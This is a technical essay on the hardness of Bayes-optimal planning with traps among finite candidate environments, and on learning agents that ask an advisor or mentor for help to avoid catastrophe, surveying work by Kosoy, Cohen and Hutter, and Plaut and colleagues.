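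Many of these histories share a posterior. In a bandit, the order of the results doesn't matter, so the agent needs only four counts, one for each combination of action and observation. For 20 steps, there are 1,771 possible sets of counts. But in an MDP, the agent needs a count for each possible transition. In the earlier example of an MDP with ten states and 40 transitions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3 × 10¹⁵ sets of counts for 20 steps, which is more than the number of histories. Asmuth and Littman (2012) note that the MDP over states and posteriors grows exponentially with the amount of history the agent retains.

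Bandits with independent levers are a well-known exception. The agent can compute a number for each lever, called its Gittins index, from that lever's results alone, and pulling the lever with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. This method usually doesn't apply to a list of candidates, because a result on one lever can be evidence about another.

### A cheap substitute when mistakes are reversible

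Posterior sampling avoids the tree because it plans for only one candidate at a time. Suppose the list contains 100 MDPs, each with 50 states and four actions. Value iteration, a standard planning method, sweeps repeatedly through the states to improve its estimates of their values. Each sweep takes about 50 × 50 × 4 = 10,000 multiplications, and at γ = 0.99 about 459 sweeps bring the error below 0.01. Planning for one draw takes about 4.6 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Updating the posterior takes another 100 multiplications per step.

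Posterior sampling also achieves nearly the best possible value if γ is close to 1 and every candidate lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Its value falls short of the average of the candidates' optimal values by its Bayesian regret, and the Bayes-optimal value can't exceed that average. The gap in value between posterior sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy is therefore at most this regret, so it tends to 0 as γ approaches 1 in classes where the regret does.

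Kosoy calls this weak feasibility. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and candidates, but only if the prior is given as an explicit list. Such a list can be far too long to write out, and a realistic model of the world can have more states than any computer could store.

At a fixed γ, acting on a sampled candidate can still be much worse than following the Bayes-optimal policy. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) describes a corridor with a reward at one end. The agent starts in the middle, x steps from either end, and believes each end is equally likely to hold the reward. The Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and reaches an end in x steps. An agent that draws a new candidate at every step keeps changing direction at random and needs x² steps on average, which is 2,500 instead of 50 when x = 50. Following each draw for longer removes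 this problem, but Guez and colleagues found that it can still perform poorly for an agent that discounts future reward.

### Posterior sampling among traps

With traps, the gap no longer closes as γ approaches 1. Suppose the agent has to choose between two first moves, one of which is fatal. It gives a probability of 0.9 to the candidate in which the left move is fatal and 0.1 to the one in which the right move is. The Bayes-optimal agent goes right and dies with probability 0.1. A posterior-sampling agent goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, so it dies with probability

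0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Out of a hundred such agents, 18 would die on average instead of 10, however patient they were.

The difference is larger when the agent can enter the trap in every phase. Suppose an agent on a ledge earns 0.6 per step while it stays there. If it jumps, it gets 1 per step forever under candidate A and 0 forever under candidate C. The prior probability of A is 0.1. Jumping has an expected reward of 0.1 per step, so the Bayes-optimal agent stays. Staying gives no evidence about which candidate is true, so a posterior-sampling agent on the ledge draws A with probability 0.1 in each phase and jumps when it does. The probability that it jumps within 50 phases is 99.5 per cent.

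The agent's regret vanishes in classes without traps only if each phase takes up a shrinking share of its lifetime as γ rises. The number of draws per lifetime then grows without limit. On the ledge, the agent therefore jumps earlier and earlier relative to its lifetime, and its value falls towards 0.1, while the Bayes-optimal value stays at 0.6.

### Why traps make planning NP-hard

A fast method better than posterior sampling might handle traps. Kosoy posed the question of whether one exists as an open problem. The hardness results she knew of ruled out computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly, but not approaching its value as γ tends to 1. A later answer showed that the problem is NP-hard even if every candidate environment is deterministic.

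A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

One way to prove the result uses a corridor with n switches. The agent sets each switch up or down as it passes and can't turn back. Each candidate has its own list of winning settings, such as "switch 1 up or switch 2 down". Once the agent makes a winning setting for the true candidate, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes the last switch without winning, it gets 0 forever. The agent considers the N candidates equally likely.

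The agent can't learn anything useful on the way, because its choices after winning don't matter and, until it wins, its earlier choices determine everything it has seen. A deterministic policy therefore amounts to choosing a setting for all n switches in advance. For γ close to 1, the policy's value is the share of candidates in which that setting wins.

Take two switches and three candidates:

- switch 1 up or switch 2 up;
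- switch 1 up or switch 2 down;
- switch 1 down or switch 2 up.

Setting both switches up wins in all three candidates, so the Bayes-optimal value is close to 1. If we add a fourth candidate, "switch 1 down or switch 2 down", each of the four settings loses in exactly one candidate, and the value can't exceed 3/4.

Deciding whether some setting of the switches wins in every candidate is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem, with switches as variables and candidates as clauses. The Bayes-optimal value is close to 1 if such a setting exists and at most 1 − 1/N otherwise. A fast planner whose error was always well below 1/N could tell these cases apart and so solve the satisfiability problem. A moderate expected lifetime is enough to keep the two values apart. More than nN steps suffices, which is 40,000 steps for 100 switches and 400 candidates. Each candidate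 has only n + 2 states and two actions, so the difficulty doesn't come from the size of the MDPs.

The difficulty comes from the trap at the end of the corridor. If the agent could return to the start, it could set all the switches up on its first pass and all of them down on its second. Every candidate has at least one winning setting, so the agent must win on one of the two passes, and the loss from a failed first pass vanishes as γ approaches 1.

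The same corridor shows that even checking whether a class is learnable is NP-hard, as Kosoy also points out. If one setting wins in every candidate, an agent that uses it has vanishing regret. If none does, every policy, including a random one, loses with probability at least 1/N, averaged over the N candidates, so its regret can't vanish in all of them.

The deterministic problem is hard only if the number of candidates grows. With N deterministic candidates, the posterior depends only on which ones the observations have not ruled out, so there are at most 2^N posteriors. Five candidates give at most 32, and the agent can plan over all of them, but a hundred candidates give up to about 10³⁰.

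### How good can an approximation be?

The hardness result that settled Kosoy's question rules out only errors much smaller than 1/N, which is a weak limit when there are many candidates. For a stronger limit, suppose each candidate's list in the corridor has exactly three winning settings, on three different switches. An agent that sets each switch by a coin toss then loses with probability 1/8 in each candidate, so its value is about 7/8. A theorem by Johan Håstad implies that, unless all NP problems have fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can reliably beat this value by any fixed margin, even when some combination of settings wins in every candidate. So for these corridors, a fast planner can't guarantee a value within 0.1 of the Bayes-optimal one.

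Kosoy's open questions are about what a fast algorithm can guarantee instead. She wants a lower bound on its value relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, and a proof that no fast algorithm can do much better. She also wants the algorithm to do better on easier problems. Without traps, its regret should vanish at close to the best possible rate, and if the traps are small, the extra loss should be proportionally small.

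She suggests measuring progress by what share of the gap between a simple baseline policy and the Bayes-optimal policy an algorithm can close. This seems sensible, because it excludes reward that any policy would collect. But the corridor is a difficult case here too. If the baseline already wins in 7/8 of the candidates, Håstad's theorem means no fast algorithm can guarantee to close any fixed share of the gap. A positive answer would therefore have to restrict the prior or the choice of baseline.

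### Reaching a goal with certainty

Researchers who verify control systems study finite sets of candidate environments under the name multiple-environment MDPs. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced the model for two candidates. One of its examples is a medical treatment that has to work for two populations of patients, even if doctors can't tell which population a patient belongs to. The simplest task is to reach a goal state, and a policy's value is its lowest probability, across the candidates, of ever reaching that state.

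This is a worst-case value, so it can differ from the prior-weighted value that a Bayesian agent maximises. In the two-button problem, tossing a coin gives the best worst-case probability of success, 1/2, while a Bayes-optimal agent can pick one button without randomising. The two standards agree only on whether success is certain. If every candidate has a positive prior, the average probability of success is 1 exactly when the probability is 1 in each candidate.

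*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a card game to distinguish two kinds of certainty. The agent may look at the top card of a shuffled deck and put it back as often as it likes, but it may guess only once.

If one of the 52 cards is missing, the agent can keep looking until it has seen the other 51, which takes about 230 looks on average. It then knows which card is missing, so it wins with probability 1. If the deck has a duplicate of one card, the agent can guess the card it has seen most often. Its chance of winning approaches 1 the longer it looks, but never reaches 1 because a run of misleading draws is always possible.

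| Question about the policy's success in every candidate | Fixed number of candidates | Any number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Can it have probability 1? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Can it come as close to 1 as we like? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Can it reach a given probability below 1? | NP-hard even for two | An algorithm can approximate the best probability in doubly exponential space |

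PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and they are at least as hard as satisfiability and probably harder.

We can also use the results in the second row to determine when some classes are learnable. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step once it reaches the goal, and could always reach the goal if it knew the true candidate. Regret can then vanish in every candidate exactly when the probability of success can come arbitrarily close to 1 in all of them. A computer can therefore check learnability in polynomial time if the number of candidates is fixed. If the number is not fixed and transitions are random, the check is PSPACE-hard, which is probably worse than the NP-hardness in the corridor.

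### Maximising expected reward

Expected reward is harder to handle than certainty because the agent has to trade off the candidates when it can't do well in all of them. In reinforcement learning, a latent MDP is a model in which one MDP is drawn at random from a list and the agent doesn't see which. When the list and the probabilities are known, the latent MDP is the mixture environment, and its optimal policy is the Bayes-optimal one.

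Raskin and Sankur give an example with two candidates in which the best such policy needs unlimited memory. The agent repeats an action whose results have different probabilities under the two candidates. At a random time, it must choose between two other actions, one that leads to the goal under the first candidate and one that leads there under the second. With equal priors, it should choose the action that leads to the goal under the candidate with the higher likelihood. The wait can be arbitrarily long, so no finite memory can always keep track of which candidate that is.

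If the agent can decide when to stop gathering evidence, it can succeed with probability 1 − ε for any ε > 0 using finite memory. The memory it needs is on the order of ln(1/ε)/η², where η is the smallest positive difference between the two candidates' transition probabilities. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.01 this is about 29 when η = 0.4 and about 46,000 when η = 0.01.

Raskin and Sankur also prove the NP-hardness result in the table, which holds even if the agent can never return to a state it has left. In their problem, the policy has to reach a separate target probability of success under each of two candidates, so the theorem doesn't directly show how hard it is to maximise a prior-weighted average over them.

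For longer lists, we can treat the problem as planning in a POMDP where the hidden part of the state, the identity of the true candidate, never changes. According to the lecture slides *POMDP*, finding the best policy for a polynomial number of steps is NP-complete in deterministic POMDPs and PSPACE-complete in stochastic ones. Planning for a list of MDPs over such a horizon can't be harder than this. Having a fixed hidden part does help when the agent has no deadline for reaching its goal. Chatterjee and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide whether the probability of success can come arbitrarily close to 1 for any list of MDPs, while no algorithm can decide this for every POMDP.

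### When learning ends early

These results describe the hardest lists of candidate environments, but Brunskill argues in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that an agent can compute the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently in many problems with a finite set of candidates. In her experiments, that policy substantially outperformed a leading algorithm that guarantees near-optimal behaviour on all but a limited number of steps.

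Arumugam and Singh point out that planning gets easier once the agent knows which candidate is true. From then on, it only needs that candidate's optimal policy, so the tree can stop there. They define the information horizon as the first step by which the agent is guaranteed to know the true candidate, whatever policy it follows.

Their method first solves each candidate separately. It then plans over states and posteriors only up to the information horizon and uses the values from those solutions for the remaining steps. Suppose there are three candidates with ten states and two actions each, a grid of 5,000 possible posteriors and a lifetime of 1,000 steps. Ordinary planning over all state-posterior pairs takes about 3 billion operations. With an information horizon of ten steps, their method takes about 31 million.

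The condition is very strict, because the information horizon is infinite if even one policy might never identify the true candidate. In the safe-lever example, always pulling the safe lever is such a policy. The horizon is also infinite if a lever pays out with probability 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the candidate, since no finite number of pulls makes the agent completely certain. In the problem with 1,024 keys, the display makes the horizon finite, because the agent knows the right key after ten digits whatever it does.

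To relax the condition, Arumugam and Singh merge similar posteriors. They choose a finite set of representative posteriors so that every possible posterior lies within a total variation distance δ of one of them. Posteriors close to certainty can then count as certain. For a lifetime of H steps, they prove that the resulting policy loses at most

4δ × (H − 1) × H²

in total reward. For a lifetime of ten steps, keeping the loss below one step's reward requires a δ of about 0.0003. Two candidates then need about 1,800 representative posteriors. For 100 steps and a loss of at most ten steps' reward, they need about 200,000. Each further candidate multiplies the number by a factor of the order of 1/δ, so the method suits only short lists and short lifetimes. Arumugam and Singh add that a designer will seldom know the information horizon, which their algorithms need as an input.

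### Planning by simulation

Another approach is to examine only a sample of the tree. Guez and colleagues' method, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), simulates many futures from the agent's current position. For each simulation, it draws one candidate from the current posterior and uses it to generate all the results. BAMCP doesn't need to update the posterior inside the tree, because candidates that fit a simulated history badly rarely produce it. With 10,000 simulations of 20 steps each, it needs 10,000 draws from the posterior instead of up to 200,000.

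Unlike posterior sampling, BAMCP combines these draws before it acts. On the ledge, about nine in ten simulated jumps end with no further reward, so the agent stays where it is.

Guez and colleagues compared the two methods on real data about 8,124 mushrooms, of which 51.8 per cent are edible. At each step, the agent sees 22 features of a mushroom and eats or ignores it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is 1 for eating an edible mushroom, 0.75 for ignoring one and 0 for eating a poisonous one, so eating at random is worse than eating nothing. With a γ of 0.97 and no initial data, BAMCP did better than a policy of ignoring every mushroom, although the data didn't come from its prior. Posterior sampling with the same prior did worse than BAMCP, even when both methods had some labelled examples. The prior allowed for an unlimited number of mushroom types, so it was not a short list of candidates,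 and eating a poisonous mushroom lowered the agent's reward without ending its life.

BAMCP provably converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows, but it has no guarantee for a finite number. The corridor of switches suggests why a general finite-simulation guarantee would be hard to get. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, and if a polynomial number of simulations were always enough to find a good setting, BAMCP would be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

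Asmuth and Littman prove a finite-time theorem for a related tree search. Their agent acts nearly Bayes-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps, provided the search works well enough. In an environment with traps, however, a single bad step can permanently reduce the reward the agent can obtain.

### Starting from actions known to be safe

In her own proposals, Kosoy gives up full Bayes-optimality and looks for structure that a fast algorithm can use. In the first, which she calls the expanding safety envelope, each candidate has a set of actions marked safe in each state. The agent chooses at random among the actions marked safe in every candidate until it knows the transition probabilities of the part of the environment where it ends up. It then removes the candidates that don't fit, which may increase the number of actions marked safe in all the remaining ones, and repeats the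 process.

The agent with the two buttons and the meter could use this method, starting with the meter as its only safe action.

Kosoy argues that a computer can check in polynomial time whether the process will uncover enough safe actions for an optimal policy, whereas checking learnability in general is NP-hard. But the method rejects some classes that are learnable. For example, in the corridor with two switches and three candidates, setting both switches up always wins, but no action at the second switch is safe under all three candidates, so the agent can't start.

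She hasn't proved a regret bound for this method. She also leaves open whether a fast algorithm can find the most probable part of a prior for which the method works. She suspects that it can only find a part that is nearly as probable.

### Learning about one's own planning problem

Kosoy's more ambitious proposal is a "metacognitive agent", which can run programs and learn from their output as well as from the world. Its prior may contain traps and be unlearnable. The sketch requires only that the agent can quickly compute the probability of the next observation after any history, which it can do for a short list of small MDPs. The agent can therefore simulate its own mixture environment, even though it can't compute the best policy for it.

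The agent uses the simulator to test simplified descriptions of its planning problem. A description might consist of a short rule for choosing actions and the claim that following it never causes a long-term loss. In a corridor of switches, the rule might be to set every odd-numbered switch up. If that rule wins in every candidate environment, the agent could discover it in simulation without searching through all the settings.

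The proposal has two parts. A learning algorithm looks for a simplified description that fits the simulations. It doesn't have to balance exploration against reward, because a simulated disaster does no harm. A control algorithm then chooses real actions that are good according to the description. As the agent gains experience, it repeats the search with its current posterior, so it can use a simple description that becomes available only after the agent has dropped some candidates.

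This approach doesn't contradict the hardness results, because it guarantees the agent nothing when no simple description fits. It assumes that running most programs has no irreversible side effects. Kosoy presents the proposal as a sketch, without a theorem on how much of the Bayes-optimal value such an agent would obtain. No one has yet shown which families of descriptions are both simple enough to learn quickly and rich enough to cover the traps that matter.

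## Can an advisor restore the guarantee?

If the agent can consult an advisor who avoids the traps, its regret can vanish even in classes that no agent could learn alone. Kosoy proved this in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* for a finite list of MDPs. Her agent can let the advisor choose the action at any step, and it does so on a shrinking share of steps as it becomes more patient. The advisor can earn far less than the best policy but must never enter a trap. Critics doubt that such an advisor exists.

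### A machine with two buttons

Suppose a machine earns 0.2 per step while it idles. It has a red button and a blue button. Pressing one runs the machine at full speed for a step, which earns 1. Pressing the other breaks it permanently, and it earns 0 from then on. The good button is red under candidate X and blue under candidate Y. Without help, the agent can only guess a button or leave the machine idling, so its regret can't vanish under both candidates.

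Now the agent has an advisor who lets the machine idle nine times out of ten and otherwise presses the good button. The agent knows this habit but not which button is good. At each step it can act directly or delegate. If it delegates, the advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees what the advisor did.

The agent can delegate until the advisor presses a button, learn from this that the button is safe, and then press it at every step. This takes ten delegations on average. The agent loses 0.8 on each of about nine idle steps, or 7.2 in total, so its regret at γ = 0.9999 is about 0.0007. The advisor's own policy earns only 0.28 per step, a regret of 0.72, because it doesn't press the button every time.

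### What the advisor has to do

Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that enters a trap.
- With a probability above ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long run, meaning optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

An earlier version of the work, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls the advisor "merely" sane because it assumes much less about the advisor than a still earlier setting did. In that setting, only the advisor could see the reward, and the advisor's most likely action had to be the optimal one. The weaker assumption is enough when the agent can see the reward.

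Each hypothesis now pairs an MDP with a policy for the advisor. The MDPs share the same states, actions and rewards, so the agent is uncertain only about the transition probabilities and the advisor's policy. The pairing makes the advisor's behaviour evidence about the environment. In the machine example, the advisor sometimes presses red under the first hypothesis and sometimes presses blue under the second. As soon as the advisor presses red, the probability of Y drops to 0, before the agent has seen any reward from the button.

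Always delegating isn't enough, even with a sane advisor. In a bandit no lever is a trap, so an advisor who pulls levers at random is ε-sane for any ε below one over the number of levers. An agent that always delegates to this advisor earns the levers' average reward forever.

### When the agent delegates

Kosoy's algorithm is posterior sampling with a safety check. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses and has two settings, a phase length T and a threshold η.

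1. Every T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis from the posterior. It plans to follow a policy that is optimal in the long run under this hypothesis, using only actions that the hypothetical advisor takes with a probability above ε.
2. Before each action, the agent checks the action against all surviving hypotheses. If the advisor has some chance of taking that action in the current state under every one of them, the agent takes it directly. Otherwise it delegates.
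3. The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
4. The agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below η. If it discards the one it drew, it spends the rest of the phase on any actions that pass the check, and delegates when there are none.

The check works because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. As long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so neither the agent nor the advisor enters a trap.

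Without the threshold η, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep forcing the agent to delegate. Discarding hypotheses that fall below η prevents this, but the agent may discard the true one. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the chance that it ever does so is at most η(N − 1), which is 0.9 per cent when N is 10 and η is 0.001.

This algorithm also avoids the planning problem that makes the Bayes-optimal policy hard to compute. The agent solves each MDP separately, then only has to update N probabilities and look up N advisor policies at each step. It never has to weigh one candidate's traps against another's, because it leaves those decisions to the advisor.

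### Where the bounds come from

Kosoy proves that, with suitable choices of η and T, the agent's normalised regret under every hypothesis is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For an expected lifetime of a million steps, with all constants set to 1, the regret bound is about 0.03 and the number of delegations is about 32. The second result bounds the probability of exceeding a given number of delegations, not the average number, so it allows for rare lifetimes in which the agent discards the true hypothesis.

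The regret bound comes from a sum of four terms. Averaged over the hypotheses, the regret is at most a constant C times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ) × T × ln N / η) + (1 − γ) × T × ln N × (1/ε + A) / η².

Here A is the number of actions, and t̄ is the average over the hypotheses of t, which measures the loss from a recoverable error. Kosoy defines t through the rate at which the optimal values change with γ. One recoverable error reduces the normalised value by at most roughly (1 − γ)t, so if t is 9, the loss is at most about nine steps of full reward.

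The first term accounts for the risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis. Kosoy first analyses an imaginary agent that receives a signal naming the true hypothesis whenever it is about to discard that hypothesis. The real agent behaves identically except in the rare lifetimes when that signal would have appeared, and regret never exceeds 1.

The second term is the reward lost by changing plans between phases. Ordinary posterior sampling also has this loss when there are no resets. Since every action so far was safe, each change loses only about (1 − γ)t on average. A lifetime contains about 1/((1 − γ)T) phases, so the total loss is about t/T.

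The third term is the reward lost by following false hypotheses, and it follows from the same information argument used for ordinary posterior sampling. If the drawn hypothesis leads to lower rewards than the true one would, those rewards are evidence against the drawn hypothesis.

The fourth term is the loss from delegating, and its analysis contains the main new idea in the proof. Suppose the agent delegates because its planned action failed the check. The advisor takes this action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis but never takes it under some other surviving hypothesis, so watching the advisor helps to tell the two apart. Both hypotheses have probability at least η. If the agent delegates because no action passes the check, every action the advisor could take rules out at least one surviving hypothesis.

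In both cases, the expected information gain is at least of order ηε. The agent's prior has an entropy of ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). In the machine example, each delegation reveals the truth with probability 0.1, so it yields 0.1 × ln 2 nats on average. Dividing the prior's entropy of ln 2 nats by this gives the ten delegations we found before. The regret bound also allows for each delegation spoiling a phase of T steps. It grows by another factor of 1/η because the proof compares the agent with one that happens to draw the true hypothesis.

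A smaller η lowers the first term and a longer phase lowers the second, but each change raises the last two. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4). The agent has to know γ in advance to choose these settings, so the theorem gives a different agent for each γ.

### How loose is the bound?

To get a bound for every hypothesis, Kosoy multiplies the average by N. With the best settings, the regret is then below

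C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t̄ + 1) × (1 − γ))^(1/4).

With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.05, t̄ = 9 and the unspecified constant C set to 1, the product of the factors before (1 − γ) is about 5.5 × 10⁸. To bring the bound down to 0.1, 1 − γ must be about 1.8 × 10⁻¹³. That is an expected lifetime of 5.5 trillion steps, or about 175,000 years at one step per second.

We can put these numbers into the sum of four terms, with η = 0.001 and phases of 1,000 steps. The last column includes the factor of ten for the worst hypothesis.

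| Source of loss | Term | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | ηN | 0.10 |
| Changing plans | t̄/T | 0.09 |
| Following false hypotheses | √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) | 0.006 |
| Delegating | (1 − γ)T ln N (1/ε + A) / η² | 0.10 |

These add up to about 0.3 rather than 0.1 because the shorter formula absorbs the difference into its constant. Most of the bound comes from the threshold, the changes of plan and the delegations. The loss from following false hypotheses, which is the main loss in ordinary posterior sampling, adds little here.

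The corresponding bound on delegations is less alarming. With the same numbers, the probability of more than ten million delegations is at most about 0.2. Ten million would be only about one delegation every 550,000 steps.

The machine example shows that the bound can be far above the agent's actual regret. The example has two hypotheses, three actions, an ε just below 0.1 and a t̄ of 0.8. At γ = 0.9999, the bound is about 0.57, while the agent's regret is 0.0007. The formula requires a lifetime of about ten million steps to guarantee a regret of 0.1, but the agent reaches that regret with an expected lifetime of about 60 steps.

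The bound depends most heavily on the number of hypotheses. Doubling N multiplies the required lifetime by more than 64, and halving the regret multiplies it by 16. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the numbers of states and actions are also possible, but leaves them to future work. For now, the theorem shows that an advisor can make regret vanish, but it is of little use for predicting how long a lifetime a particular agent would need.

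### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of finitely many MDPs. Their agent has a countable list of environments, each of which may depend on the whole history, and a countable list of policies that its mentor might follow. They assume only that the lists include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive number.

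At each step, the agent collects the most probable environments until their combined posterior probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then looks for the policy whose lowest value across these environments is highest. This is the reverse of the optimistic agent's rule. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs another way to discover better policies.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples one environment and one mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates the value of that policy in that environment. It lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's pessimistic value is zero.

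In the machine example, with X and Y equally likely and a β of 0.95, the agent leaves the machine idling, because each button breaks it under one of the two candidates. Idling has a value of 0.2, and the mentor's policy has a value of 0.28. Suppose the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest. If the drawn mentor presses the button that is good in the drawn environment, the agent asks with probability 0.04. This happens half the time, so the agent asks on 2 per cent of steps. It again needs ten requests on average, but they take about 500 steps. This agent learns which environment is true from the reward that follows the mentor's choice. The choice alone isn't enough, because the two lists are separate.

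Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's future value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks the mentor tends to 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor tosses a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however large β is.

The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program of limited complexity could recognise. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause that event. The proof uses a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter used similar environments to build dogmatic priors. Until the event happens, observations can't distinguish the two environments, so the twin keeps its share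 of the posterior. If β is high enough to include the twin, the pessimistic value of causing the event is zero, so the agent prefers some other action or asks the mentor.

The probability of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior. For a twin with a prior of 0.01, a β of 0.9999 keeps the probability to at most 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor take every action for a period before the agent starts can raise the weight of the true environment, and the twin's weight rises with it. Nobody has to specify the disaster in advance, but the list of candidates must include a twin for it. A short list usually has no such twins, so a designer would have to add one for each kind of disaster.

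The same theorem applies to useful events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, even one that would lead to a discovery. The performance result also gives no convergence rate and, like asymptotic optimality, ignores the reward lost to earlier mistakes.

### Carrying advice over to similar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start with an agent that never sees exactly the same situation twice, unlike an agent in a small MDP, which sees the same states repeatedly. At each step the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor to choose the action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes, and the product of these probabilities is its chance of surviving all T steps. The agent aims to survive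 almost as often as the mentor would while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

They assume that advice carries over between similar inputs. If the agent uses the mentor's action for one input at another input a distance d away, its chance of avoiding catastrophe there differs by at most L × d from its chance with the right action, for some constant L. In a later paper, they give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

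This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. Knowing which action is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent faces a million random inputs. If it asks for help 1,000 times, at least nine tenths of the sections contain no advice, and the agent has to guess there. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of survival is roughly one in 77,000, while the mentor always survives. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

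The outcome changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. Plaut and colleagues measure learnability by the class's VC or Littlestone dimension, standard measures of how freely a set of rules can fit arbitrary data. Their agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action, and asks for help if the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor advised the predicted action. Because the learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be, the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's tends to 0.

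They left open whether the same could work in an MDP, where the agent must also earn reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, showed that it can in MDPs with infinitely many states and permanent mistakes. They compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state, so an agent that enters a trap keeps losing reward for the rest of its life. Because one wrong action can lose up to T steps of reward, it is not enough for the average risk per step to vanish. They therefore use the earlier result that the total risk vanishes, and multiply that total by about T to bound the lost reward.

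Both the lost reward and the number of requests grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table shows the resulting share of steps with a request, with all constants set to 1.

| Dimensions | Share after a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10¹² |
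| 10 | 0.53 | 10⁴⁴ |

The agent learns only from its requests, so its requests have to cover the whole space, and the number of small regions to cover grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and one of its steps takes a lot of computation. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of requests.

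| Work | Environments | What the advisor must be like | Guarantee | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | N finite MDPs | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Regret against the best policy of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) | Of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any countable class | Any policy on a countable list | Future value at least the mentor's in the limit | Probability tends to 0, with no rate |
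| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Inputs with a risk of catastrophe at each step | A policy from a learnable class, with advice that carries over | Chance of survival approaches the mentor's | A vanishing share of steps |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | MDPs with infinitely many states | The same | Average reward approaches the mentor's | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in T steps |

In one dimension, if we set T to 1/(1 − γ), both agents lose reward at a rate of T^(−1/4) per step. But Kosoy's agent makes only about T^(1/4) requests, compared with T^(3/4) for Plaut and colleagues' agent, and it approaches the best possible reward even if its advisor earns little. It can do so because it sees rewards and starts from a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth, while the other agent starts with no model of the environment. Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's bound as growing linearly with the number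 of states, but her theorem contains no such factor. The bound depends on the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, ε and t̄.

### Is a safe advisor too much to assume?

In an online discussion of the approach, a critic asked Kosoy why anyone should assume such an advisor exists. To know which of an AI's possible actions are catastrophic, a person would have to understand much of what the AI understands about the world, and giving people that understanding might be most of the problem.

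Kosoy replied that a person may well act sanely when left alone but not when sharing control with an AI. If the AI acts for an hour exactly as the person would have and then hands over control, the person sees the results but has no memory of the reasons behind them, and so can't carry on with the same plan. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary, recording their reasoning as fully as possible. The diary would count as part of the environment, so an agent that imitates the advisor would have to keep it up to date too.

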